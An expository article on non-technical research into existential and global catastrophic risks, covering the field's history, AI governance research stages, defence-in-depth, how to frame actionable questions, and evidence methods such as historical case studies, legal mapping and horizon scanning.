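# Non-technical research on existential risk mitigation and how it is organised

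## What the work is and how it differs from technical research

Researchers who work on existential risk mitigation look for ways to prevent human extinction or a loss from which humanity could never recover. In technical research, engineers and natural scientists build things, test them, or model how the physical world would behave. Non-technical researchers study what governments, companies and the public would have to do before a protective measure could work, and sometimes help them do it. Most hazards raise both technical and non-technical questions.

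A very large volcanic eruption throws fine particles into the stratosphere, where they block some of the sunlight, so temperatures drop and harvests shrink in many countries in the same year. Climate modellers can work out how much light would get through and for how many seasons, and agronomists can estimate what wheat would yield in those conditions and which crops would do better. Even if they get all of this right, somebody still has to find out things that climate models don't cover, such as who holds the grain stocks and on what terms they would part with them, whether exporting countries would go on selling, and who in each country has the authority to ration food.

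Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 provided a small test of whether governments restrict food exports in a crisis. *The impact of the Russia-Ukraine conflict on the extreme risk spillovers* (2023) cites an International Food Policy Research Institute count of more than 20 countries that had done so by 28 May, including Argentina, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Turkey. *Impact of the Ukrainian crisis on the global food security* (2023) uses a network model of the wheat trade to estimate the consequences. In the model, a country that loses imports first cuts its own exports, spreading the loss over its customers, and goes short itself only when it has no exports left to cut. If Ukraine's wheat exports fall by half, about 4.8 million more people drop below the minimum dietary energy requirement, and these indirect restrictions cause most of the shortfall in the worst-hit countries.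 The result depends a good deal on the political assumption that every government looks after its own population first. The events of 2022 suggest that this is plausible, but an eruption that hit several big exporters at once would be a much harder test.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse that leaves survivors but no prospect of recovery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of vast worldwide harm, from which recovery may be possible. Most writers treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks.

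Definitions of a global catastrophe set different thresholds for the harm involved. Sundaram and Mani (2025) collect several in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, and call the numbers arbitrary. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, which has become a common shorthand. Luke Kemp and colleagues raised it to a quarter in 2022 and added severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Covid-19 killed perhaps 20 million people on the upper estimates, which exceeds the 10 million threshold but is far below a tenth of the population. The influenza of 1918 also fell short of a tenth, killing at most about 5.4% of the people then alive.

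The definitions also help explain why estimates of volcanic risk differ so widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcanic eruption in the next century at about 1 in 10,000. Mani, writing earlier with the volcanologist Michael Cassidy, put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as 1 in 6, and argued that figures like Ord's lead funders to neglect the hazard. The second estimate is more than 1,600 times the first, but it covers any eruption that could threaten civilisation, while Ord's covers only those that would destroy humanity's long-term prospects. Some of the gap comes from the size of the eruption each had in mind. Much of the rest depends on food stocks, trade and government, which determine whether a few terrible years lead to permanent harm.

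Mitigation is anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, less severe or easier to recover from. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's (2024) history of the field, summarises a similar scheme of prevention, response and resilience by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg. Nobody knows how to prevent a great volcanic eruption, so nearly all the work on volcanoes is response and resilience. For an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, prevention comes first.

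Non-technical research is mainly about people, institutions, law, policy or values rather than the engineering of a technology. Some projects produce a paper, while others, usually called implementation projects, produce a measure that people use, such as an emergency plan or a standard.

### What earlier researchers took mitigation to be

People have studied existential risks for decades without agreeing on what it would mean to reduce them. Beard and Torres sort the field into a prehistory and three waves. Sundaram and Mani give a shorter version that starts with the scientists from the prehistory and moves Bostrom into the second wave. The waves overlap, and individual scholars have moved between them. Beard and Torres are also participants in the field. They count Torres as a contributor to the latest wave, and they judge the first two rather severely.

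The field's forerunners were mostly scientists alarmed by their own subjects. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Ten years later Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto against nuclear war, which led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss arms control. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan publicised nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if burning cities filled the stratosphere with soot, in a mass-circulation magazine before the scientific paper appeared. They took mitigation to mean warning governments and the public, and bringing dangerous technology under political control. Einstein wanted a supranational body to be the only holder of nuclear weapons. Many of them distrusted measures that would reduce the harm from a catastrophe, such as civil defence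 and famine relief. Beard and Torres attribute this partly to a fair worry that the measures wouldn't work, and partly to a fear of moral hazard, the tendency to take greater risks once some protection is in place. The campaigning may well have had an effect. Mikhail Gorbachev reportedly told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation, though one remark is weak evidence. Campaigning offers little help with risks such as volcanic eruptions, which nobody causes.

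The first wave proper began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier writers had mostly studied one threat at a time. Bostrom grouped together all events that could destroy humanity's future and proposed one rule for them, which he called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. The rule rested on two philosophical commitments. One was total utilitarianism, which holds that more good lives make a better world, so losing a huge future population would be an enormous loss. The other was transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits. Transhumanists needed some of the most dangerous technologies to reach the future they hoped for, so mitigation research also had to find out how to develop them safely. Researchers took their working method from the scientists. They sorted risks by main cause, traced the chain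 of events from trigger to disaster, and looked for a step that could be prevented. Beard and Torres object that this method works only where a few simple chains lead to disaster.

From about 2009, effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, brought money and many new people to existential risk research. Its members ranked causes by how neglected, tractable and important they were, and put AI and engineered pandemics near the top. Mitigation research became in part a question of where another researcher or grant would do the most good. The philosopher Nick Beckstead also widened the range of strategies to include "broad" ones, such as improving education and the political system, as well as "targeted" ones aimed at a particular risk. Almost all the broad strategies are non-technical.

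Researchers in the third wave, many of whom came from disaster studies, earth science and public policy, shifted their attention from the hazard to the society it strikes. Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge proposed in 2018 that a global catastrophe requires a critical system that breaks, a mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to prevent or contain it. For the eruption, these would be the food supply, the particles in the stratosphere, and the measures governments failed to take. Mani and colleagues argued in 2021 that ordinary eruptions could have global effects if they struck near shipping lanes and submarine cables. On this view, mitigation research involves finding and repairing weak points that leave society vulnerable to many hazards, but often nobody is responsible for them. Sundaram and Mani cite a mapping exercise by Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, who found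 that international law covers several hazards, usually inadequately, and that the governance of underlying drivers and vulnerabilities is far less clear.

### From a broad goal to a rule in force

The waves differ over what to aim at and leave open how an aim leads to action by an official or a company. For AI, Sam Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, laid out the steps as a spectrum from foundational to applied work. Clarke covered AI governance work motivated by concern for the very long-term future, and he warned that not all work fits neatly into one category.

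Strategy research is at the foundational end and concerns which high-level goals are worth pursuing. It includes forecasting when very powerful AI will arrive, because the timing affects which goals to pursue. If such AI is coming soon, slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising. Clarke distinguishes strategy research from research with a broad scope, since a strategy question can be narrow. He thinks junior researchers often do better with narrow ones.

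Tactics research takes a goal as given and asks which plans would achieve it. Someone who wants AI developers to behave responsibly might design practices that let outsiders check what developers claim about their systems. Policy development then turns the plan into a recommendation that a decision-maker could adopt, including the exact request and its wording. Clarke's example is a white paper on how governments could monitor AI development. He says this stage involves less solitary thinking than research and many more meetings, because the author has to learn who has authority over the matter and what they care about.

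Advocates decide who should put the request to whom, and when. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was engaged in advocacy when it urged the government to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The last stage is policy implementation, in which civil servants or companies carry the policy out. For example, a developer implements a corporate policy when it adopts rules for publishing research that could be misused, like those the industry body Partnership on AI recommended. Clarke insists that details can be decisive at this stage, since a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. He places field-building, which means bringing people into the field and making them more effective, outside the spectrum.

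Later stages also inform earlier ones. Advocates learn what a ministry will not accept, and the drafters revise. Researchers who know which proposals are politically feasible may choose different questions. The left-to-right picture is best read as a list of necessary jobs in no fixed order.

A reader who replied to Clarke thought the spectrum probably worked outside AI, but doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet passed through every stage, and asked for cases from climate or nuclear policy. That doubt is less justified now. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several developers' frameworks contain if-then commitments, which are promises to take set precautions once a model reaches a set level of capability, and a few jurisdictions have started to turn such practices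 into law. The companies may still not keep these promises. Outside AI, the spectrum fits the eruption example fairly well. A strategist might ask whether to concentrate on producing more food in the dark years or on sharing what remains. If the answer is sharing, a tactics researcher compares reserves with trade agreements, a drafter writes the clause that keeps exports open, a diplomat persuades other governments to accept it, and customs officers apply it.

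### Two ways to draw the line

Two ways of separating technical from non-technical research classify some real projects differently. The first is by method, so that research is technical if it uses engineering, mathematics or natural science. The second is by object, meaning what the researcher is trying to understand or change.

The wheat-trade paper is both technical and non-technical. It uses a mathematical model of a kind familiar to physicists to study what governments do with grain when they are short of it.

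The field of technical AI governance presents the same difficulty. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) define it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI, where "technical" refers to methods from the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. They place it within AI governance, alongside work in law, economics and philosophy, and separate it from AI safety because it does not aim to make AI systems safer directly. They see three uses for it. Technical work can show where a rule is needed, as when progress in video generation points to a coming problem with deepfakes. It can help decision-makers judge how well their options would work. It can also provide means of enforcement, such as a way to confirm where an AI chip is located, or a way for an outside auditor to test a model without seeing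 its internals.

The same field divides into technical and non-technical work when it is sorted by what each project studies. An engineer who makes a chip harder to tamper with is working on hardware, even if the result is useful to a regulator. Someone who maps the supply chain for chips, or turns the aims of a law into requirements that a company can meet, is working on an economy or a legal system, even if they are a computer scientist. Reuel and colleagues warn against techno-solutionism, the habit of relying on technical fixes for social problems. They also name a question that probably needs mainly non-technical answers: how to include the countries that AI affects in international decisions about it.

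*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 article by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, starts from the fact that developers train AI systems partly on human judgements, which have biases and gaps. One training method it discusses is debate, in which two AI systems argue for competing answers and a person picks the winner. Debate is sound only if honest arguments tend to win in front of ordinary judges. AI systems of the time could not argue well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the machines' parts in experiments designed by social scientists. This is experimental psychology, with human participants and no machine learning, but it serves AI engineering because its purpose is to find out whether a training procedure will work.

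University departments and fellowship programmes will probably care more about sorting research by method, because they have to know what skills to select for and teach. Sorting by object is more useful to anyone following a mitigation strategy from start to finish, because it groups everyone working on the same obstacle, whatever their training. However, it requires someone to judge what a project is mainly about, and reasonable people will disagree about cases such as a chip that reports its location to an export authority.

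### Why technical measures need institutions

The international reports on AI safety, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, show the division between technical and non-technical work shifting over two years. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim edition chaired by Bengio (2024), devotes its section on mitigation to technical approaches. It states that political, legal and social interventions are outside the section's scope but "equally important", and that nobody puts technical solutions into practice in isolation.

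The omission looks rather awkward beside an earlier section of the interim edition, which describes four societal conditions that make many AI risks worse. Developers who compete for market share may have little incentive to spend on safety. Regulators struggle to keep up. Opaque systems make it hard to establish who is liable for harm, and it is very difficult to track how people train and use the models. A better training method would remove none of these conditions, yet the interim edition offered only technical remedies.

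A safeguard protects people only if somebody pays for it, installs it and leaves it on when it slows the product down, and somebody else checks. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on tests for dangerous capabilities, but that there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision about how much risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model even if the tests were flawless.

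Institutions in turn depend on technical tools, because a rule is worth little if nobody can check compliance. Reuel and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden signals that mark text or images as machine-made. Policymakers are keen on them, but it is unclear whether current methods can do what policymakers want. Some measures also need institutions less than others. For example, farmers would plant a hardier crop without a treaty if it also paid better in normal years.

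By November 2025, the second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covered technical and non-technical practices together, and the 2026 edition also covers both. Its chapter on risk management has separate sections for organisational practices, technical safeguards and societal resilience. The distinction between technical and non-technical work still shapes how the material is arranged, but it is not applied consistently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe continuous monitoring as an automated process, yet include it in a table that they say leaves out technical methods. They also stop before the later steps of Clarke's spectrum, since the report makes no policy recommendations.

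They bring the two sides together as defence-in-depth, which combines technical, organisational and societal measures so that if one layer fails, another can still prevent harm. They compare this to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut the risk substantially. They add that the approach suits accidents, malfunctions and misuse better than it suits systemic risks, the slower harms that come from AI spreading through society.

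Layers help most when they fail independently, but relying on the same institution can make them fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three safeguards fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Now suppose that all three also need the same regulator to act, and that it fails to do so one time in twenty. Total failure becomes about fifty times more likely, and adding a fourth safeguard under the same regulator would hardly change that. An institution can be one more layer or something that every layer depends on. In the eruption example, a grain reserve, a promise to keep exports open and a rationing plan all rely on the cabinet keeping its word in a frightening month, so all three may fail together if it doesn't.

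## Choosing a question that someone could act on

"Will governments keep their promises in a famine?" is a reasonable worry but a bad research question, because it doesn't specify which governments or promises to study, and no official is waiting for the answer. Much of the skill in strategy and tactics research is turning such a worry into a question that one person could answer and another could act on.

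### Whether to wait for clarity

Carrick Flynn thought it was especially hard to choose a question that someone could act on in AI policy, as he wrote in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn recruited researchers for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and managed its AI strategy programme, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He thought the field was stuck because its main questions were huge, vague and entangled with one another. For example, whether AI researchers should publish openly depends partly on whether countries are likely to race each other, which depends partly on how fast AI improves and in how many places.

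Flynn's remedy was "disentanglement research", a term he admitted to making up. It means working out what the concepts and questions should be in an area where both are unclear, so that economists, lawyers and others have something definite to study. His model for this was Nick Bostrom, but he couldn't say much about how to do it. He had tried and failed, thought the ability was rare, and knew of no good way to spot it except a record of past success. Ben Garfinkel, whom Flynn quotes in an endnote, gave a more helpful example, which was to ask how AI might plausibly develop and how the best policies would differ between those scenarios. With a decent list of scenarios, people could at least say that a policy would help in two of them and do nothing in another.

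Flynn concluded that a lot of concrete policy work had to wait. He thought nobody knew, for example, whether there should be a national AI lab or whether developers should face strict liability for accidents, meaning that they pay even if they were careful. He also thought guessing was dangerous because policies are hard to reverse. Campaigners who have just won a law will struggle to win its opposite, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. He firmly recommended only that governments fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good and avoid arms races. Even the last recommendation gives limited guidance because, as Miles Brundage pointed out in comments on a draft, there are many ways to avoid a race and nobody knew which was best. A joint international project might leak information, for instance, and paying developers to accept inspections would have its own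 drawbacks.

The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", so it is better evidence of how people in the field thought in 2017 than of what anyone should do today. Some of the replies still hold up. One commenter doubted that the bottleneck would ever clear, and suggested that "start iterating and create feedback loops" might be better than waiting. It is very hard to foresee every way a policy could go wrong, but governments often get a chance to correct it.

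Another commenter described the harms of delay. People die while a sanitary standard is pending. Less careful people make recommendations in the meantime, and the influence they gain tends to last. Early mistakes are also less harmful to learn from than late ones, as long as somebody can undo them. The commenter conceded that nobody may know in advance which actions are reversible, and thought this deserved research too.

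The commenter also objected to conceptual analysis as a method, saying that ten clever outsiders theorising about the medical establishment would produce nonsense that anyone with years of experience in it could refute in minutes. AI strategy also depends on complicated organisations, so a researcher might learn more from a few years inside a ministry.

Whether to act now or wait probably depends mainly on how easily a measure can be reversed. If a government can easily repeal a rule, such as a duty to report large training runs, then trying it is a good way to learn whether it works. A national project to outbuild a rival is harder to reverse, because the rival will respond and may not stop when the project does. So the case for waiting is strong for a few measures and weak for many others. Companies and some governments have gone ahead with safety frameworks and laws while people still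 disagree about the strategic questions.

### Asking the field what to aim for

Four years after Flynn's post, the disagreement was at least as wide. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he reported very little consensus, even on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. Agreement may have declined over the previous few years, perhaps because more people were involved.

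Muehlhauser was mainly concerned with "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" and less specific than a particular project. An example from global health is developing a cheaper malaria vaccine. He thought a few such goals for AI were clearly worth pursuing, including some research on making AI systems reliably do what their designers want, and making people more aware of how hard it is to be confident that a complex system is safe and secure. For many others, he couldn't tell whether success would do good or harm, which makes it hard for a funder to decide whether to support them.

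Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey on the problem from Rethink Priorities, a think tank. Its researchers, writing under their forum names, describe the design in MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022 they wrote to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable, and 107 replied. The researchers asked how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and what other goals they would suggest. They also asked for each respondent's overall plan for getting through the development of very powerful AI, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, and when they expected such AI to arrive.

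Asking about funding was sensible, because the organisation that commissioned the survey had grants to decide on. The survey has been less useful to other people, because MichaelA and MaxRa published the design without any findings and put a summary of the results in a separate folder with rules about sharing them. At first readers had to request access. By July 2023 anyone with the link could open the folder, but the sharing rules remained. The timing was also unlucky, since the survey closed at about the time ChatGPT's release changed which AI policies governments were willing to consider. A survey also can't settle whether a goal is good if well-informed people don't know, because it shows how opinion is spread rather than who is right.

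People agree much more readily about specific measures. For GovAI's *New Survey* (2023), experts rated 50 practices for companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. On average, 85.2% agreed that companies should follow each practice, and only 4.6% disagreed. Even for the most disputed practice, avoiding sudden jumps in capability, only 16.2% disagreed. Agreeing was fairly easy, because respondents could endorse every practice without choosing between them or saying who should pay. Still, people who can't agree on whether AI progress should be faster or slower may well agree that someone should test a model before its release.

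That makes narrow questions attractive, and Muehlhauser offers them as one of two ways into strategic research. In most cases, he recommends that newcomers first study widely, talk at length with experienced people, and spend time inside a government or a leading AI company. The alternative is to take a narrow question that someone with more of that background has picked out as likely to inform action, even if the newcomer can't fully see why. This gets useful work done sooner, but it also means that a small group chooses the questions.

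### Starting from scenarios

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, found another way to generate questions. They work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the agenda gives their team's view, which isn't necessarily MIRI's. They started with four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI:

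- Countries build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. At some point they use it to bring about a "Halt", which might last for decades.
- The US government races to build advanced AI itself and to control its development worldwide.
- Governments go on leaving AI companies mostly alone.
- Rival countries slow each other down by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

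For each scenario, Barnett and Scher asked what would have to be true for it to work, what the main difficulties would be, how the world might move from it to something safer, and what a successful ending would look like. In the sabotage scenario, for example, a country's threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is credible only if the country can see the rival's progress and wreck the project before the rival gains a decisive advantage. So the project's security can't be too good, but if it is very bad, terrorists can steal the AI model. One of their questions is therefore whether leading projects will have security strong enough to keep out non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. An intelligence analyst could start work on that question, but wouldn't know where to begin with "would mutual sabotage be stable?"

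Barnett and Scher list about 400 questions in this way. They mark the ones that are still too vague to be projects, the ones best suited to US officials or AI developers, and the ones that nobody can usefully tackle yet. For the questions they consider most important, they also show in which scenarios the answers would help. Trends in the computing power needed for the most advanced systems matter in all four scenarios, as does a plan for responding to an AI emergency, so both are good choices for a researcher who doesn't know which scenario is coming. Garfinkel wanted something similar in 2017, but for policies rather than research questions.

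Because the questions are conditional, they also avoid some of the entanglement that worried Flynn. Researchers can ask how a US national project would measure its lead over China without first deciding whether the project would be wise. Barnett and Scher call the idea reckless but still list questions about it, including how the people running such a project would recognise that it had become too dangerous.

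The disagreement remains, but it now affects the choice of scenarios and how much attention each one gets. Barnett and Scher think human extinction is the default outcome if companies or governments soon build AI far more capable than people, and they devote most of the agenda to the Off Switch. Someone who expected AI to be easier to control would probably want many more questions about how to regulate companies lightly and well. Barnett and Scher also admit that many of the 400 questions are still one or two steps away from a well-scoped project.

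### Finding the points where someone could intervene

Researchers understand what an asteroid would do much better than what a future AI system would do. They still have to find where a person or institution could change the outcome, and two classifications help with that.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) applies its three-part scheme of critical system, spread and failed prevention to an asteroid impact. Nobody has the means to deflect the asteroid, so it hits and raises a cloud of dust, which spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the food system. Each part suggests non-technical questions that the paper doesn't address.

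Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid with a one-in-fifty chance of hitting the Earth in twelve years. Engineers can work on how to deflect it, but someone also has to decide whether that chance justifies the cost of a mission, and whether to commit the money now or wait for better measurements. A deflection that only partly works might move the point of impact from one country to another. Which governments would have to consent to that, and who would compensate the people newly at risk?

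Food shortages spread through trade, as importers found when exporting countries restricted sales in 2022. No law will keep dust out of the stratosphere, so its spread seems to be a matter for physicists only, but a non-technical researcher could ask what would persuade exporters to keep selling when their own harvests were failing. There may also be ways to produce food without sunlight. In normal years the factories might make nothing that anyone wants to buy, so a researcher could ask who would pay to keep them ready.

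Avin and colleagues also divide failures of prevention by level. A person may misjudge a risk, an institution may have too few staff or bad incentives, and international rules may go unmonitored or unenforced. They class the Fukushima nuclear accident as an institutional failure because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also had the job of promoting it. That suggests also asking whether the agency advising on an asteroid deflection mission would receive the budget for it.

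Comparing hazards can change which questions look worthwhile. Asteroids, very large eruptions and nuclear wars all threaten food by dimming the sun, so a good answer about food reserves would be useful in all three cases. Avin and colleagues add that overlap alone doesn't make a measure a priority, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each hazard also matter. Their tables cover only the systems that hazards affect and how they spread, leaving out prevention failures because these split each hazard into many narrower cases. For example, a pandemic that starts because a government underfunded its veterinary surveillance is a different policy problem from one that starts with a laboratory accident. Most of the non-technical questions come from these prevention failures, so researchers have to work out the cases themselves.

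Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, approach the problem as lawyers and borrow from disaster studies. They write existential risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard in a risk is the external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is how the two meet. An earthquake is a hazard, and it becomes a risk when buildings or institutions that it could bring down (vulnerability) stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). Nobody has measured these quantities for existential risks, so they can't be used to calculate one. Separating them is still useful because lowering any one of them lowers the risk, so people can reduce vulnerability or exposure even when they can't do anything about the hazard.

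Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerabilities by how they came about. Some are part of being human, such as our need for food and air. Others result from omission, where nobody took a protective measure, or from negligence, where people built something without taking proper care over its dangers. Governments and other groups maintain the rest on purpose. The world's lack of an asteroid defence programme and its lack of a supervolcano warning system are both omissions. But Liu and colleagues classify asteroid defence as technology that exists and hasn't been deployed, and supervolcano warning as technology that nobody has yet developed. Someone who wants asteroid defence should therefore study budgets and responsibilities, while someone who wants supervolcano warnings mainly needs scientists.

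Intentional vulnerabilities need a different kind of question. One example is a nuclear force that is ready to launch on warning of an attack, even though warning systems make mistakes. Officials know the danger and accept some of it for the sake of deterrence, so they would learn little from a paper proving that accidents are possible. They might be more interested in whether they could add a delay without weakening deterrence.

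This approach has limits. Liu and colleagues accept that some conceivable hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable, would be so extreme that vulnerability and exposure would hardly matter. They also warn that a neat technical fix can give politicians an excuse to ignore harder changes. A government might pay for asteroid deflection, for example, then consider the problem solved and leave its food supply as fragile as before.

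### Who would decide differently?

Either classification will give a researcher far more questions than anyone could answer. One way to choose is to ask whose decision the answer could change, when they have to make it, and which answer would change it.

The person deciding could be a funder rather than a minister. An answer to Garfinkel's question about scenarios wouldn't help a civil servant drafting a rule this month, but it could help a funder choose between grants, with the next funding round as the deadline. Some foundational work won't pass even this looser test, but it may still be worth doing as a gamble that somebody will find a use for it later.

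Barnett and Scher ask how viable compute governance is, meaning control of AI through the chips and computing power it needs. That question is too broad to act on, because it could concern almost any government and almost any rule. They then narrow it to whether the US government can stop China from getting enough computing power to have dangerous models, which identifies someone who could act. To be actionable, the question would also need a date, such as the next revision of the export rules, and a result that would lead officials to tighten the rules or give them up.

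An answer to "How would an asteroid impact affect international cooperation on food?" could fill a good book, but no one in particular would do anything differently after reading it. Suppose a country imports most of its grain from two suppliers, and its agriculture ministry must decide by the March budget whether to raise its emergency reserve from three months' supply to six. The officials assume that both suppliers would keep selling in a bad year, but say they would pay for the larger reserve if either supplier's government could stop exports by decree. The research question is then whether either government has that power, which a lawyer could probably answer in a few weeks.

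Before she starts, the lawyer should ask the officials what would change their minds, and preferably get their answer in writing, since they can easily claim to be open-minded about a result that doesn't exist yet. If they would refuse the money whatever she found, she should look for another question or another ministry.

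## Gathering evidence about events without precedent

The lawyer in the grain example can look up whether a supplier's government has the power to stop exports by decree, but not whether it would use that power in the second year of a volcanic winter, because the modern grain trade has never been through one.

Researchers usually evaluate a policy by its outcomes. To find out whether a lower speed limit saves lives, for example, they compare deaths on roads that have it with deaths before the change or on similar roads elsewhere. They cannot do this for measures against human extinction, because there are no past cases to count and no second world without the measure to compare with ours. In a chapter of Beard and Hobson's (2024) *An Anthology of Global Risk* that reviews ways of estimating existential hazards, SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox cite Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic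 predictions cannot be verified by repeated experiment.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens provides little evidence about whether a measure to prevent it worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that a treaty cuts the chance of a huge nuclear war over the next twenty years from 5% to 2.5%. That would be a great achievement, but twenty years without such a war would be hardly any evidence that the treaty worked, because that outcome was 95% likely without the treaty and 97.5% likely with it.

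Researchers therefore study other things, such as past disasters, existing laws and simulated crises, and reason from them to the catastrophe.

### Evidence from the past

In a historical case study, a researcher picks an episode that resembles the feared event in the relevant respect, reconstructs what people did and why, and asks whether the same causes would operate again. The export restrictions of 2022 are a useful case because governments imposed them under real pressure.

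The usual error is to choose cases that suit the argument. Researchers can find examples to support either view of whether governments cooperate in disasters, for instance. Larger collections of cases give some protection, but they involve more judgement than they seem to. Luke Kemp's MOROS dataset records how long states have lasted, to help researchers study collapse. Compiling it required deciding what counts as the end of a state, and Beard and Hobson report that the dataset's creators regard it as a qualitative overview of expert opinion.

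When there are enough past events, researchers can count them to estimate a yearly probability, as they have for asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. For an event that has never happened, they can multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. For example, the chance that research on enhanced influenza viruses starts a pandemic depends on how often laboratory workers become infected and how often containment then fails. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby made this calculation, and so did the virologist Ron Fouchier. They used the same simple model, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. They disagreed about which past accidents were a fair guide to the laboratories in question, and Fouchier argued that the estimate should allow for rising safety standards. Estimates based on past events can also be too low. David Manheim, who has studied pandemic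 risk, points out that modern travel, crowded cities and factory farms may have made a global outbreak more likely than it was in the past.

The historical record can't include events that would have prevented us from existing, such as an asteroid impact that wiped out our ancestors, so the absence of such events is partly explained by the fact that we are here to look for them. Researchers call this the anthropic shadow. Rare events can also be absent by chance. Beard, Rowe and Fox give the example of an asteroid of a size that hits the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. The chance of seeing no such impact in a century is about 67%, and an analyst who had data only from a century without one would probably underestimate the risk. Gordon Woo proposes counting near misses too, such as asteroids that passed close by. This works well for asteroids, because astronomers can calculate their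 paths, but it is harder for nuclear crises, because historians disagree about how near some of them came to war.

Engineers combine the steps more carefully, using a fault tree. They start from the failure and work backwards, asking at each point which events would have to happen together and which would be enough alone. A Bayesian network is similar, but it allows for causes that influence one another, such as a political crisis that makes a false alarm both more likely and harder to dismiss. Even when the probabilities are guesses, either diagram can help a policy researcher see where an extra safeguard would block several routes to disaster.

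### Mapping laws and institutions

Some useful evidence requires no forecasting. Anyone can read the treaties and statutes now in force and see which duties are missing. Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp surveyed the international rules on global catastrophic risk in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020), which Beard and Hobson include in their anthology. For such a survey, researchers list the hazards and the conditions that make them worse, then look for the agreements and organisations that deal with each. For every agreement, they need to know who has joined, what its members have promised and whether anybody checks compliance.

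Kemp and Rhodes found gaps in the governance of underlying vulnerabilities. These gaps are a good reason to ask who, if anyone, is dealing with the concentration of grain exports in a few countries, but they don't show that a new treaty is the right response.

The typical error with this method is to mistake a rule on paper for protection in practice. For example, the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as Sundaram and Mani describe it, names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and emerging technologies, so a researcher could count them all as covered by American law. But the act requires officials to assess such risks and account for them in disaster planning, which a country can do without storing any extra food. Gaps in the law can also mislead, since a food-aid agency can feed people after an eruption without a treaty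 on volcanoes. To find out what a rule or a gap means, the researcher usually has to talk to the officials who would be on duty in a disaster.

### Scanning for unfamiliar threats

The methods described so far depend on somebody having thought of the hazard. Horizon scanning is the search for early signs of threats and opportunities that few people have noticed. Bonnie Wintle, Mahlo Kennicutt and William Sutherland describe it in another chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, drawing mainly on conservation science, where researchers have run a scan every year for more than a decade.

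The organisers first decide how broad the scan should be. The US Forest Service began one scan with "natural resources and the environment", found this far too broad and narrowed it to forests. In the annual conservation scan, about 25 experts spend several months reading papers, news and reports and talking to colleagues. Each expert anonymously submits two to five issues, and everyone scores the whole list for novelty, plausibility and potential impact. The organisers keep about twice as many issues as they finally want. Each participant investigates roughly five of these, usually outside their own specialism, in the hope that they will have fewer preconceptions. The group then meets to debate the shortlist, scores it again in private and publishes the top 15.

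Participants tend to drift towards issues that are important but already familiar. One remedy is to ask everyone whether they have heard of each issue and drop the well-known ones. Software can search far more material than people can, but it needs search terms, which are hard to choose for a threat that nobody has identified. It also can't search material that organisations keep private.

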